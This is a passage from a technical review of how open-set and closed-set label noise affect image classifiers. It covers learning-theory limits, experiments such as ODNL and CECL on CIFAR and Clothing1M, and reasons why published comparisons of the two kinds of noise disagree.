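At this early stage, open-set noise does slightly less damage than symmetric noise, and much less than closed-set errors that all point to the same wrong class. With only two classes, all closed-set errors point to the same wrong class, so open-set noise always does much less damage. The calculation does not cover what happens once the network starts to memorise, and it assumes that outside images share nothing with the known classes. Still, it extends the argument beyond a single image and gives a reason to expect the gap between the two kinds of noise to depend on the type of closed-set noise and the number of classes.

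An older branch of learning theory, which compares corrupted labels with corrupted examples in two-class problems, seems to support the opposite view. Under *random classification noise*, labels flip at random while the inputs remain intact. Many types of classifier can still reach any level of accuracy with enough data, as long as fewer than half the labels flip. Under *malicious noise*, an adversary replaces a share β of the examples, both input and label, with any examples it chooses. To guarantee a test error of at most ε, β must stay below ε/(1 + ε), so an error of 10% allows only about 9% corruption.

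The limit comes from a counting argument. Suppose two classification rules disagree on a share ε of all inputs. Genuine examples from that region make up (1 − β)ε of the training set and support the true rule. If β is at least (1 − β)ε, the adversary can supply an equal number of examples that support the false rule, and more data will not help the learner tell which rule is right.

Open-set noise resembles malicious noise because it changes the input as well as the label. But a malicious adversary can place its examples exactly where the known classes are hardest to tell apart, and it can use ordinary images of cats labelled "dog", so malicious noise includes the worst closed-set noise as a special case. Open-set images, such as leopards or house numbers, are not positioned to cause damage. The pessimistic limit for malicious noise is relevant to those that land among the known classes with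 misleading labels, but it gives little reason to expect the same damage from the rest.

### Experiments on CIFAR100-O and ImageNet-O

Feng and colleagues built two datasets to test their theorem, CIFAR100-O from CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-O from ImageNet. They took the known and outside classes of each dataset from the same collection. Many earlier experiments had combined two collections, which can differ in image quality, cropping and style as well as in the things they show. Such differences might make outside images unusually easy to separate, or harmful for reasons unrelated to their labels. Feng and colleagues labelled the outside images in one of two ways. *Easy open-set noise* spreads the labels evenly over the known classes, while *hard open-set noise* labels each outside class as the known class it most resembles.

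The team approximated the overfitted case by training a PreActResNet18, an 18-layer network, from scratch on the noisy data and testing the final model. For the fitted case, they froze the weights of a pretrained ResNet18 and trained a single linear layer on its features. A linear layer has too little capacity to memorise many individual labels, so it should mostly learn general patterns in the noisy data.

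On both datasets and in both set-ups, open-set noise had a "significantly smaller impact" on test accuracy than closed-set noise at the same rate. The paper plots this comparison as curves and does not quantify the gap in its discussion, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

Feng and colleagues report accuracies on CIFAR100-O for open-set noise alone. With plain cross-entropy training, accuracy fell from 84.6% at 10% easy noise to 71.4% at 40%, and from 87.2% to 82.9% with hard noise. According to a separate theorem in the paper, hard noise is also less harmful than easy noise to overfitted networks.

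A drop of 13 points is much more than the single-image analysis would suggest. Adding more outside images should barely change the score if they hardly count in the test. Spillover, shared features and lost clean data are likely explanations for the difference. The theorem seems to rank the two kinds of noise correctly here, but error inflation at single images is a poor estimate of how much open-set noise lowers accuracy.

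The experiments that train from scratch support this view more strongly than those that use a frozen network. Training from scratch lets the noisy labels distort every layer, so it includes the effects that the theorem leaves out. Open-set noise was still milder, which is evidence against the claim that fitting outside images damages the shared features as much as closed-set errors do. The frozen network cannot provide such evidence, because its features stay the same whatever the labels are. Feng and colleagues give a ResNet pretrained on ImageNet as an example of this set-up. Such a network would already have learned many of the outside classes in ImageNet-O from correct labels, which should make it unusually good at separating them from the known classes.

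At moderate noise rates, the gap in the frozen set-up is also larger than the idealised fitted case can explain. In the idealised case, closed-set noise should do no harm as long as the correct label remains the most common one for each image. A real linear layer learns from a limited number of images and cannot match the label probabilities exactly, so this imperfect fit probably causes some of the damage.

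Zhao and colleagues' results on noisy versions of CIFAR-100 offer another check, because their outside images also come from the same collection as the known classes. The mixture that includes outside images scored lower than closed-set noise at the same nominal rate, but its nominal 20% is actually 36%. A straight line between the closed-set results at 20% and 50% symmetric noise gives about 25.5% accuracy at 36% noise, almost four points below the mixture's 29.37%. At an actual rate of 60%, the same method gives about 12.8% for closed-set noise, compared with 13.87% for the mixture. The mixture therefore has a small advantage when the actual noise rates are matched, though part or all of it could come from the mixture's smaller number of known classes.

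## The view that open-set noise can protect a network

In the analysis by Feng and colleagues, error inflation is never negative, so an outside image can at best be harmless. However, Wei, Tao and colleagues (2021) report in *Open-set Label Noise Can Improve Robustness Against Inherent Label Noise* that adding a large number of outside images with random labels to a partly mislabelled training set can raise accuracy on the known classes.

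Most of the experiments described so far replaced clean images with outside ones. Wei and colleagues used an *addition design*, which adds outside images to the training set without removing any clean ones.

### Adding mislabelled images to CIFAR-10

The team trained WRN-40-2, a 40-layer network, on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs with ordinary cross-entropy. The outside images came from 300K Random Images, a collection of natural images that contains none of the CIFAR classes. The team gave each one a random label from the ten known classes, which stayed fixed throughout training. For comparison, the team repeated the experiment with extra images from CIFAR-5m, a large set of synthetic images that imitate CIFAR-10. These show known classes, so their random labels are closed-set noise, except for the one in ten that is correct by chance.

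Every weight update used 128 CIFAR-10 images and 128 extra images, however large the extra set was. With a larger set, the network therefore saw each extra image less often, but the amount of noise in each update stayed the same. Over 200 passes through CIFAR-10, the network would see each extra image about 2,000 times if the set held 5,000 images, and about 33 times if it held 300,000.

With clean CIFAR-10 labels, a small set of images from outside the known classes did some harm, but the harm shrank as the set grew and eventually disappeared. Extra images of the known classes lowered accuracy at every set size, and the results varied widely across the five runs.

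The team repeated the experiment with 40% symmetric noise in the CIFAR-10 labels. A large enough set of outside images now raised test accuracy above that of ordinary training, even though it increased the share of wrong labels in each update from about 40% to about 70%. Extra images of the known classes still lowered accuracy.

### The capacity account

Wei and colleagues explain this with a hypothesis from Arpit and colleagues, who found that a network of fixed size needs longer to memorise a larger dataset. A network can fit only a limited number of arbitrary labels in a given amount of training. Outside images with random labels use up some of this capacity, which leaves less for memorising the wrong labels in the original data. They interfere less with learning the correct labels because the network learns general patterns first.

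As evidence, Wei and colleagues plot the training loss on the originally mislabelled images around the 140th pass, when the learning rate drops tenfold. This loss fell more slowly when there were more outside images, so the network was slower to memorise the original errors. But the cause may not be a shortage of capacity, since anything that makes training less steady could have the same effect.

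The account makes more sense as a claim about speed, in which the outside images delay memorisation and training ends before it is complete. Capacity cannot simply mean the number of labels the network can store, because the networks of Zhang and colleagues could memorise whole datasets of random labels. Even the claim about speed is uncertain, because Attri and Guth found that larger sets of random labels can take fewer passes through the data to memorise.

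Experiments by Arpit and colleagues give the account mixed support. To measure how long memorisation takes, they replaced some training images with random pixels, which is closer to open-set noise than to a wrong label on a real image. Adding images lengthened training much more when the data contained noise. But they found that a network needs more capacity to reach its best accuracy when some training images are random pixels. They suggest that spare capacity lets the network fit the noise without disturbing what it learns from real images. If so, noise that uses up capacity could just as well harm the network's accuracy.

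In *Open-Sampling*, a later paper from the same group, Wei, Tao and colleagues (2022) use outside images to help with training sets in which some classes are much rarer than others. They warn that simply merging a large outside set with the training data would take up too much of the network's capacity and make training hard to complete.

A comparison of two networks of different sizes hints that capacity is the wrong explanation. With 40% symmetric noise, the method that Wei and colleagues built on these findings raised the accuracy of WRN-40-2 from 77.55% to 86.29%, and that of ResNet-18 from 58.60% to 80.88%. ResNet-18 has about five times as many weights, so if the capacity explanation were right, it should have had more capacity to spare and gained less protection. It gained far more, probably because it had memorised more of the wrong labels to begin with. The two networks were also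 trained with different settings, so the comparison is only weak evidence.

Another assumption is that less memorisation means better accuracy. Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, tested this by giving every training image a second, random label and adding an output layer that tried to predict it from the network's features. They penalised the features whenever this layer succeeded, until it did no better than guessing. On ImageNet, the penalty raised the test accuracy of a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches) by 1.5 points, to 68.5%. On CIFAR-100, even a weak penalty lowered the test accuracy of a different network.

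Becker and colleagues suggest that memorisation helps when a dataset contains too few examples of some kinds of image. But their main experiments used correct labels, so a memorised image could be a useful guide to others like it. Memorisation can do much more harm when 40% of the labels are wrong. Their result is therefore a reason not to assume that outside images would protect a network trained on mostly clean data, and Wei and colleagues found no benefit in that setting.

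### Fresh labels in every pass

If the labels of the outside images never change, a network can eventually memorise them, and the protection should then fade. An endless supply of new outside images would prevent this, but nobody has one. Wei and colleagues instead keep the images and change their labels. They call the method Open-set regularization with Dynamic Noisy Labels, or ODNL. Each update has four steps:

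1. Draw a batch of training images with the labels they came with, right or wrong.
2. Draw a batch of outside images.
3. Give each outside image a new label, drawn evenly from the known classes.
4. Change the weights to reduce the combined loss on the two batches.

The combined loss is

L = L_train + η · L_out

Both terms are average cross-entropy losses, and η sets how much the outside images count. The method does not require knowing which training labels are wrong. It also works when added to other methods for noisy labels, whose loss then replaces L_train.

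The network can no longer fully learn the outside images. The best it can do is give each of the ten classes a probability of 10%, which still leaves an average loss of log 10, or about 2.3, on these images. Wei and colleagues chose η from five values between 0.1 and 5 by comparing them on 5,000 images with noisy labels, so they needed no clean data for this choice.

### The noise that ODNL adds to the gradient

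Wei and colleagues also analyse what the outside images do to each update. Suppose the network gives an outside image the probabilities q_1 to q_k for the k known classes, and the image's random label is j. The loss is −log q_j, so by the chain rule its gradient with respect to the network's weights is

z = −∇q_j / q_j

ODNL adds η times z to the gradient from the training images. Since every label is equally likely, the average of z over the possible labels is

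z̄ = −(1/k) Σ_j ∇q_j / q_j

The effect is easier to see in the features just before the last layer. There, by the formula given earlier for any labelled image, the gradient is Σ_c q_c w_c − w_j. This is the sum of two parts:

- a steady part, Σ_c (q_c − 1/k) w_c, which moves the network towards giving every class the same probability
- a random part, w̄ − w_j, where w̄ is the average of the weights w_c over all classes.

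Once the network gives every class a probability of 1/k, the steady part disappears and only the random part remains, because the random part depends on the label and not on the network's prediction.

From this analysis, Wei and colleagues conclude that the noise is random in direction, conflict-free and biased. Only some of this follows from the mathematics:

| Claim | What the mathematics establishes | What is argued or observed |
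|---|---|---|
| Random in direction | For a given image, z is one of k vectors, each equally likely | This steers training to solutions that generalise better |
| Conflict-free | Nothing beyond the independent choice of images and labels | The noise does not disturb learning from the training images |
| Biased | The average of z is generally not zero | The bias helps the network recognise outside images at test time |

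The argument about direction relies on *flat minima*, which are settings of the weights where small changes barely affect the loss. Earlier research links these to better generalisation, and random noise may help training escape from sharper minima. Wei and colleagues plotted the loss around the final weights of networks trained with 40% symmetric noise, and found that the surface was flat after ODNL and sharp after ordinary training. But memorising thousands of wrong labels may itself make the surface sharp, so the flatness could be a result of the protection rather than its cause.

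The claim that the noise is conflict-free has the weakest mathematical support. Wei and colleagues reason that z is independent of the training gradients because it comes from an outside image. But randomly labelled images from CIFAR-5m are just as statistically independent, and they lowered accuracy. The effect seems to depend on whether the extra images share features with the known classes. If they do, fitting a wrong label to one of them works against what the network is learning from real images of cats and dogs. This explanation is plausible, but it concerns how a trained network represents images, so only experiments can test it.

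One such experiment used blended images. Wei and colleagues mixed outside images with CIFAR-5m images, pixel by pixel, according to the formula

x′ = (1 − α) · outside image + α · known-class image

They then ran ODNL with the blends in place of the outside images, again with 40% symmetric noise in CIFAR-10. Accuracy was higher with purely outside images than with blends closer to the known classes. This supports the idea that resemblance to the known classes causes conflict, although the blends are a poor substitute for images of similar classes. A faint cat superimposed on a landscape does not resemble a cat in the way a leopard does, through its shape and texture.

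### How much accuracy ODNL gains

The main results compare plain training with ODNL on four kinds of closed-set noise. Each figure is the average test accuracy over the last five passes, from five runs.

| Original noise | CIFAR-10, plain | CIFAR-10, ODNL | CIFAR-100, plain | CIFAR-100, ODNL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% symmetric | 86.93 | 91.06 | 64.87 | 68.82 |
| 50% symmetric | 69.48 | 82.50 | 48.55 | 54.08 |
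| Asymmetric | 78.34 | 90.00 | 48.77 | 58.61 |
| 40% instance-dependent | 68.39 | 85.37 | 53.94 | 62.45 |

The gains range from about 4 to 17 points and are far larger than the variation between runs. ODNL also helped when the original noise was open-set.

The accuracies in the table are final ones, and ODNL seems to work largely by preventing accuracy from declining after its peak. With a large η, the usual fall after the 140th pass nearly disappeared. Stopping plain training at its peak would avoid part of the same decline, so the table probably overstates ODNL's advantage over the best result plain training can achieve.

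On Clothing1M, a large set of clothing pictures, plain training reached 70.17% at its best and finished at 68.23%, while ODNL reached 72.47% and finished at 72.38%. ODNL's peak was 2.3 points higher, and its late decline was about a tenth of a point rather than about two points. The outside images came from ImageNet, without its clothing classes, and the network had already trained on ImageNet with correct labels. It therefore started with features suited to these images, which may have made them easy to distinguish from the clothing pictures.

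Wei and colleagues combined ODNL with five existing noisy-label methods, and it raised the average accuracy of each one on both CIFAR datasets, although the stronger methods often gained little. With 50% symmetric noise, JoCoR, which trains two networks and encourages them to agree, improved from 88.36% to 91.17% on CIFAR-10 but only from 67.53% to 68.07% on CIFAR-100, a gain smaller than the baseline's standard deviation. ODNL probably helps less when a method already prevents most memorisation.

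### Changing labels or outside images?

ODNL adds two things to training, outside images and labels that keep changing. A comparison with *Outlier Exposure* helps to separate them. Outlier Exposure is an older method for *out-of-distribution (OOD) detection*, which means recognising at test time that an input belongs to no known class. It trains on outside images too, but its target for each of them is a probability of 1/k for every class. The loss for an outside image is

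−(1/k) Σ_j log q_j

The Outlier Exposure loss equals the average of the ODNL loss over all possible labels, so its gradient is z̄, the steady part of ODNL's gradient without the random part.

Wei and colleagues trained both on CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise and the same collection of outside images:

| Training | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.87 |
| With Outlier Exposure | 78.12 |
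| With ODNL | 86.29 |

Outlier Exposure gained a quarter of a point, and ODNL gained more than eight. Training the network to be undecided about outside images therefore barely protected it from its wrong labels. If both methods gave the outside images similar weight, nearly all of ODNL's benefit came from the unpredictable labels.

Open-set noise can help even when its labels stay fixed during training. In the first experiments, a large set of outside images raised accuracy although their random labels never changed. A network that trains on each image only a few dozen times has little chance to memorise its label, so a fixed label acts much like a new one. Wei and colleagues also found in their 2022 paper that fixed labels worked poorly with a small outside set but almost as well as changing ones when the set was large enough.

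Outside images may not be essential either. *Stochastic label noise* (SLN), a method by other researchers, needs no extra images and instead adds random disturbances that average to zero to the labels of the training images. Its peak accuracy on Clothing1M was 72.31%, compared with 72.47% for ODNL and 73.12% for the two together. SLN also led to flat minima in the plots by Wei and colleagues. When extra images are used, they don't have to show anything. In a comparison on CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise, ODNL scored 80.24% with images made of random pixels and 82.03% with real photographs.

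The protection seems to come from the unpredictable labels, and the outside images seem to help mainly because they can be given such labels relatively safely. Giving the same random labels to extra images of the known classes did harm.

The 2022 paper includes another comparison between its new method, Open-sampling, and Outlier Exposure, on a version of CIFAR-10 in which the largest class has 100 times as many images as the smallest. Ordinary training scored 71.83%, Outlier Exposure 66.74%, and Open-sampling 77.62%. This comparison is weaker evidence about changing labels, because the targets also differed in other ways. Outlier Exposure trained the network to predict common classes more often for outside images, which may have reinforced the imbalance, whereas Open-sampling gave those images the labels of rare classes more often, which counteracted the imbalance.

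Wei and colleagues also prove that evenly random labels on outside images leave the ideal classifier unchanged. If outside images make up a share m of the training data, the probability of drawing image x with label y is

(1 − m) · P(x, y) + m · P_out(x) / K

where K is the number of known classes. The second term is the same for every label, so the most probable label for x stays the same. This cannot explain why outside images are safer than known ones, however, because the same algebra applies if the extra images show known classes. It describes a classifier that has learned the label probabilities perfectly, as in the fitted case, and the experiments concern networks that memorise.

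### Outside images as extra members of a known class

Outside images can also raise accuracy when their labels are far from random. *Unlocking the Power of Open Set* treated 80% of the classes in a dataset as known, trained a network on them, and examined how the network classified images from the remaining classes. On CIFAR-10, it classified nearly all dogs as cats. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, it classified most 7s as 2s but spread the 3s over several digits. The paper calls this merging of an outside class into a known one *class expansion*, because the network's concept of "cat" grows to include dogs.

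They then took the outside images that the network had classified with high confidence, added them to the training set under their predicted classes, and trained again. Accuracy on the known classes rose on CIFAR-10 and rose more on the larger Tiny-ImageNet. The team attributes these gains to the added images making the network's representation of each class more general. A dog labelled "cat" still has fur, ears and a muzzle, and learning these features may help the network distinguish cats from lorries.

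This is nearly the opposite of ODNL. The labels follow a pattern that the network has already found, so there is little to memorise, and the images are useful because they resemble a known class. The gain also depends on "dog" not being one of the classes, since these labels would otherwise be an especially misleading kind of closed-set noise. The team compared training with and without the outside images but did not test the same images with other labels, so it is unclear how much the choice of label contributed.

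Their full method, Class Expansion Contrastive Learning (CECL), uses both similar and dissimilar outside images. It first applies an existing method to find images that are probably clean and to relabel the rest. It then averages the features of each class's clean images to form a prototype. If a suspect image is close to a class's prototype, CECL adds it to that class, even if it comes from outside. Suspect images further away become *delimiters*, and a contrastive loss pushes the known classes away from them.

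On CIFAR80N-O with nominal symmetric noise of 20%, CECL scored 77.23%, compared with 75.86% when it ignored the delimiters. With 40% asymmetric noise, it scored 68.48% and 66.73% respectively. Using dissimilar outside images as delimiters therefore added between one and two percentage points. CECL does not count delimiters as members of any known class, so the gain is evidence that the images are useful, but not that their wrong labels are. No run removed only the outside images that had joined a known class, so the contribution of class expansion to the full method was not measured.

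### Stated limits and later evidence

Wei and colleagues note that they studied only labels that have nothing to do with what the outside image shows. In practice, an outside image may look much like the class it is labelled as, and they expect that results could differ in that case. They also leave open whether synthetic images, such as ones designed to confuse the network, could replace real outside images in their method.

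The first limit matters for web data because a search for "jasmine" does not return outside images at random. Each of these images also keeps one label throughout training, and there may be too few of them to prevent memorisation. ODNL is a training technique that uses outside images the experimenter chooses, so its success does not mean that the outside images already in a dataset will protect a network.

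*Partial-label Learning with Mixed Closed-set and Open-set Out-of-candidate Examples* (He, Feng and Yang, 2023) comes closer to that situation. In partial-label learning, each training image has several candidate labels, one of which is normally correct. The method searches the training set for images that seem to come from outside the known classes and gives them new random candidate labels throughout training. With CIFAR-10 as the known classes and house numbers as the outside images, this step raised accuracy from 90.47% to 91.52% at one noise level and from 89.32% to 90.21% at a higher one. These gains are in the expected direction but only about one percentage point. The study is also not fully independent, since Feng co-authored *Open-Sampling*.

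Evidence from 2025 is less favourable to the idea that such noise is harmless in ordinary datasets. Feng and colleagues tested easy open-set noise, which resembles the random labels that Wei and colleagues used, and found that accuracy fell as its share rose. However, they used at most tens of thousands of outside images, and their training sets contained no closed-set noise for the open-set noise to protect against. Pan and colleagues combined the two kinds of noise, and doubling the number of outside images made little difference. But their method filters out suspected outside images, so it would also have removed most of any protection.

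## Why published comparisons disagree

Three studies have replaced CIFAR-10 images with outside images, trained ordinary networks on the altered data, and compared the scores with those under symmetric noise at the same rate. In 2018, Wang and colleagues found almost no difference when the outside images came from CIFAR-100. In 2019, Lee and colleagues found a very large difference. In 2021, Wei and colleagues found a gap of more than ten points in a replacement experiment, although their main experiments added outside images to a complete training set.

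| Year and network | Noise rate | Accuracy with symmetric noise (%) | Accuracy with CIFAR-100 images (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, seven-layer network | 40% | 62.38 | 62.92 | 0.5 |
| 2019, DenseNet-100 | 60% | 55.42 | 79.01 | 23.6 |
| 2021, WRN-40-2 | 40% | 77.87 | 88.45 | 10.6 |

Chance can't explain a disagreement this large. The 88.45% is an average of five runs with a standard deviation of about half a point.

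In the 2019 results, open-set noise did less harm than symmetric noise, even at higher rates. DenseNet-100 scored higher with 60% of its training images replaced from CIFAR-100 than with 40% symmetric noise (72.34%). With 60% replaced from ImageNet, it reached 86.88%, compared with 81.01% under 20% symmetric noise, despite having half as many correct labels.

### Networks and training settings

Between the 2018 and 2021 experiments, accuracy rose by about 15 points under symmetric noise and by about 25 points under open-set noise. One possible reason for the larger gain under open-set noise is that a deeper network learns separate features for images from outside the known classes, so it can fit their labels without disturbing the known classes. This would fit the 2018 ablation, in which pushing the features of suspect images away from the others recovered much of the lost accuracy.

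Too many settings differ between the papers to identify the cause. The later networks were much deeper (100 and 40 layers), trained for 120 and 200 passes instead of 100, and started from a learning rate of 0.1 instead of 0.01. The 2018 network was trained without data augmentation, and neither later paper lists augmentation among its settings. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, probably isn't the cause, because Lee and colleagues used the same value as Wang and colleagues and found the largest gap.

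The number of weights is not a sufficient explanation either. Under 40% symmetric noise, VGG-11 did about as badly as ResNet-18, and both are larger than WRN-40-2:

| Network | Accuracy with 40% symmetric noise (%) |
|---|---|
| WRN-40-2 | 77.55 |
| VGG-11 | 58.94 |
| ResNet-18 | 58.60 |

The small 2018 network lost 22 points under closed-set noise, so the damage does not always increase with the number of weights. The spread in this table is 19 points, nearly twice the gap between the two kinds of noise in the 2021 study. Comparing an open-set score from one paper with a closed-set score from another therefore gives only weak evidence of which noise is worse, even at the same noise rate.

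Wei et al. and Lee et al. each report replacement results for only one network. None of these three studies measured how the gap changes with network size or when augmentation is added, with everything else held constant. The training set-up is the most likely reason for the conflict, but which part of it matters is unknown.

### The source of the outside images

All three open-set scores in the first table come from CIFAR-100 images, so the source of the images can't explain the conflict there. It does affect the size of the gap. Wang and colleagues found ImageNet images about four points more harmful than CIFAR-100 images, whereas Lee and colleagues found them almost eight points less harmful. A mixture of the two sources scored 81.58% in the 2019 study.

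A clerical error may partly explain this reversal. A table in *Maximising the Utility of Validation Sets for Imbalanced Noisy-label Meta-learning* (2022) gives Lee and colleagues' method 83.4% for ImageNet and 87.1% for CIFAR-100. The original paper reports the reverse, with 87.05% for ImageNet and 83.37% for CIFAR-100. The original is the better authority, but if its rows were swapped, the 2018 and 2019 studies would agree on which source does more harm. Both sources would still be far milder than symmetric noise in the 2019 study.

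Researchers also differ in how strictly they screen the outside images. *Robust Training with Ensemble Consensus* (2019) used only 75 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 and 748 of the 1,000 in ImageNet, to avoid images similar to those in CIFAR-10. The 2018 study excluded only the CIFAR-10 classes themselves. Lee and colleagues describe no screening, and ImageNet contains many breeds of dog, which is a CIFAR-10 class, so some of their outside images may have been closed-set noise. That would probably have lowered their ImageNet score, so it does not explain why the score is so high.

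### Peak accuracy or final accuracy

Wei and colleagues report final accuracy, but Wang and colleagues do not say when in training they measured theirs. If Wang and colleagues reported peak accuracy, closed-set noise would look milder in their study than in the later one, and the gap between the two kinds of noise would look smaller.

Judging by their scores, both studies probably report something close to final accuracy, so the choice of which accuracy to report is unlikely to explain why they disagree. Under 40% symmetric noise, the same network reached 62.38% with plain training and 77.81% when the training method corrected for the noise with an estimated transition matrix. The network was therefore capable of much more than it achieved with plain training, and late memorisation is the obvious reason for the shortfall.

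The choice between reporting peak and final accuracy could still have a large effect on the size of the gap. In the analysis by Feng and colleagues, symmetric noise at moderate rates harms accuracy mainly through memorisation, so its disadvantage should be smaller at peak accuracy. None of the three replacement studies reports both peak and final accuracy for the two kinds of noise, so this prediction remains untested in their data.

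### The choice of closed-set noise

The gap also depends on whether open-set noise is compared with symmetric noise or another type of closed-set noise. In the 2021 study, accuracy under open-set noise is about 10 points higher than under asymmetric noise (78.34%) and 20 points higher than under 40% instance-dependent noise (68.39%).

The asymmetric noise rate is also lower than its description suggests. Wei and colleagues changed 40% of the labels in five of the ten classes, labelling some trucks as automobiles, birds as aeroplanes, deer as horses, cats as dogs and dogs as cats. Only about 20% of all labels were therefore wrong. Open-set noise affected twice as many examples but reduced accuracy less.

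Lee and colleagues used a different version, in which each corrupted label changes to one specific class and the stated rate seems to apply to every class. DenseNet-100 scored 79.18% with 20% of this noise and 56.29% with 40%. The score at 20% is close to the 78.34% that Wei and colleagues reported at a nominal 40%, as expected if about 20% of the labels in both training sets were wrong. A reader comparing the two papers at a nominal 40% would see a difference of 22 points and might wrongly attribute it to the networks.

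### Replacement and addition

Even a correctly stated noise rate does not determine how much useful data remains. The table shows what happens to CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images under different designs.

| Training set | Known-class images | Outside images | Correct labels | Noise rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 50,000 | 0 | 50,000 | 0% |
| 40% closed-set noise | 50,000 | 0 | 30,000 | 40% |
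| Replacement of 20,000 images | 30,000 | 20,000 | 30,000 | 40% |
| Addition of 20,000 images | 50,000 | 20,000 | 50,000 | 28.6% |
| Addition of 33,333 images | 50,000 | 33,333 | 50,000 | 40% |

Replacement and closed-set noise leave the same number of correct labels, but replacement also removes 20,000 pictures of the known classes. Those pictures can be of some use even with wrong labels, so the design favours closed-set noise. This makes the 2019 and 2021 results stronger evidence that open-set noise is milder.

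An addition design adds outside images to the clean training set and keeps all 50,000 correct labels. Comparing this design with ordinary closed-set noise would heavily favour open-set noise, because the network would have 20,000 more correct labels to learn from. A fair comparison adds the same number of images to the same clean set in each case, either outside images or mislabelled known-class images. The number of weight updates should also be equal, since 33,333 extra images make each pass through the data two-thirds longer.

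Wei and colleagues made this kind of comparison with their added images, and images of the known classes did more harm than images from outside them. *Sample Selection via Contrastive Fragmentation for Noisy Label Regression* (2025) reports a similar result for estimating a person's age from a photograph. The method divides the range of ages into four fragments and trains networks to tell pairs of fragments apart. For a network that separates fragments 1 and 3, an example from fragment 1 with a label from fragment 3 is closed-set noise, and an example from fragment 2 or 4 with either label is open-set noise. The experiment gradually added one kind of noise or the other to a fixed set of clean examples, and closed-set noise worsened both measures of error considerably more.

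The age experiment differs quite a bit from image classification with unrelated outside images, because its outside examples are also faces and its fragments are parts of a continuous scale. But it keeps the clean data constant, which the replacement studies do not, and its result agrees in direction with the 2019 and 2021 results.

### Unequal noise in CIFAR80N-O

Some benchmarks make open-set noise look worse by increasing the total amount of noise. CIFAR80N-O treats 20 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 as outside classes. Each class has 500 training images, so 10,000 of the 50,000 images, or 20%, are open-set noise from the start. The benchmark then corrupts a share n of the labels on the other 80%. As Zhao and colleagues state, this gives

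overall noise rate = 0.2 + 0.8n

Papers usually quote only n, and set the results beside those for CIFAR-100 with the same n and no outside images.

| Quoted rate n | Noise rate without outside images | Noise rate in CIFAR80N-O | Correct labels per known class in either dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 36% | 400 |
| 50% | 50% | 60% | 250 |
| 80% | 80% | 84% | 100 |

The last column shows that this comparison measures the effect of adding noise. Every known class has 500 images of its own and the same number of correct labels in both datasets, but CIFAR80N-O adds an average of 125 outside images to each class. For each class, this is an addition design, so a lower score means that extra noise does harm, not that an outside image does more harm than a mislabelled image of a known class. At equal overall noise rates, the estimate given earlier put the mixture slightly ahead.

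Even the harm from the extra noise is uncertain, because the scores come from different sources. Zhao and colleagues list eight methods at a quoted noise rate of 20%, and only plain training scores lower with outside images. Decoupling rises from 33.10% to 43.49%, although it scores slightly below plain training when there is only closed-set noise.

The closed-set figures also vary between papers. For Co-teaching, in which two networks choose training examples for each other, Zhao and colleagues report 43.73% without outside images, while Pan and colleagues report 56.21%. Both report 60.38% with outside images. At least one of the closed-set figures must come from a different implementation or settings. The drop of almost six points in plain training could have a similar cause.

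### The missing control

To separate the harm done by outside images from the cost of losing clean ones, a replacement experiment needs a further run on the clean remainder alone, which for CIFAR-10 at 40% noise means 30,000 images. Three subtractions then give the separate costs:

- cost of the missing images = accuracy on the full clean set − accuracy on the clean remainder
- cost of the outside images = accuracy on the clean remainder − accuracy with outside images
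- cost of the mislabelled images = accuracy on the clean remainder − accuracy with closed-set noise

This control tests whether outside images do any harm at all. If WRN-40-2 scored 92% when trained on the 30,000 clean images alone, the 88.45% in the 2021 study would mean that outside images lower accuracy by about three and a half points. If it scored 88%, outside images would be harmless, and the whole loss would come from having less data. The control can't change which kind of noise scores higher, because the clean remainder is the same for both.

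None of the three replacement studies reports this run, although the deletion run in the 2018 ablation comes close.

*Forget or Fine-tune?* reports ResNet-18 results both with and without the outside images. At a nominal 60% open-set noise, the scores are 95.11% with them and 90.98% without. Taken at face value, these scores would mean that including outside images with random labels is better than leaving them out.

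The paper describes its training sets in two incompatible ways, however. Its methods section says that outside images replace CIFAR-10 images, which would leave 20,000 clean ones at 60%. Its results section says that every CIFAR-10 image keeps its correct label, which suggests that the outside images are additions. Neither description fits the scores:

- With replacement, a network with 20,000 clean images and 30,000 outside ones would have matched a network trained on all 50,000 clean images. Lee and colleagues reached only 79.01% in that situation.
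- With addition, the clean remainder would be the whole of CIFAR-10, and training on it should have given about 95% rather than 90.98%.

Another pair of results raises the same doubt. A training set with 30% closed-set and 30% open-set noise should leave as many clean images as one with 60% open-set noise, yet the score after retraining was 75.64% for the first and 90.98% for the second. Retraining also used the same number of passes as the original run, so a smaller training set meant fewer weight updates, and part of any drop could come from this shorter training.

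The retrained scores for open-set noise alone are still plausible as a measure of what missing data costs. Under replacement, losing 60% of the images cost ResNet-18 about four points. If DenseNet-100 would lose about as much, the 2019 results can be split roughly as follows:

| Noise at 60% | Total loss (points) | Loss beyond missing data (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Outside images from ImageNet | 7.2 | about 3 |
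| Outside images from CIFAR-100 | 15.1 | about 11 |
| Symmetric closed-set noise | 38.7 | about 35 |

This estimate uses a figure measured on a different network, taken from a paper with unresolved inconsistencies, so it is only a rough guide. It suggests that the outside images did real harm in the 2019 experiment, but at most about a third as much as mislabelled images of known classes.

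## How the outside images are chosen and labelled

In the 2019 replacement experiment, outside images from CIFAR-100 lowered the network's accuracy by roughly 11 points beyond the effect of missing data, while those from ImageNet lowered it by only about three. The network and the noise rate were the same, so the effect of open-set noise can depend heavily on which images it contains. Experimenters also decide how to label the outside images, and in most studies the labels have been effectively random. Wang and colleagues kept the labels of the images they replaced, so a house number was as likely to be labelled "aeroplane" as "frog". Labels from a web search are less random, since the wrong results for "ladybug", for example, include other insects.

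### Easy and hard open-set noise

Feng and colleagues compare two ways of labelling the same outside images. Easy open-set noise spreads the labels evenly, like symmetric noise, and hard open-set noise follows resemblance, like asymmetric noise. With three known classes and two outside ones, the rows of the transition matrix could be:

| Noise and true class | Labelled "cat" | Labelled "dog" | Labelled "aeroplane" |
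|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, leopard | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Easy, wolf | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Hard, leopard | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hard, wolf | 0 | 1 | 0 |

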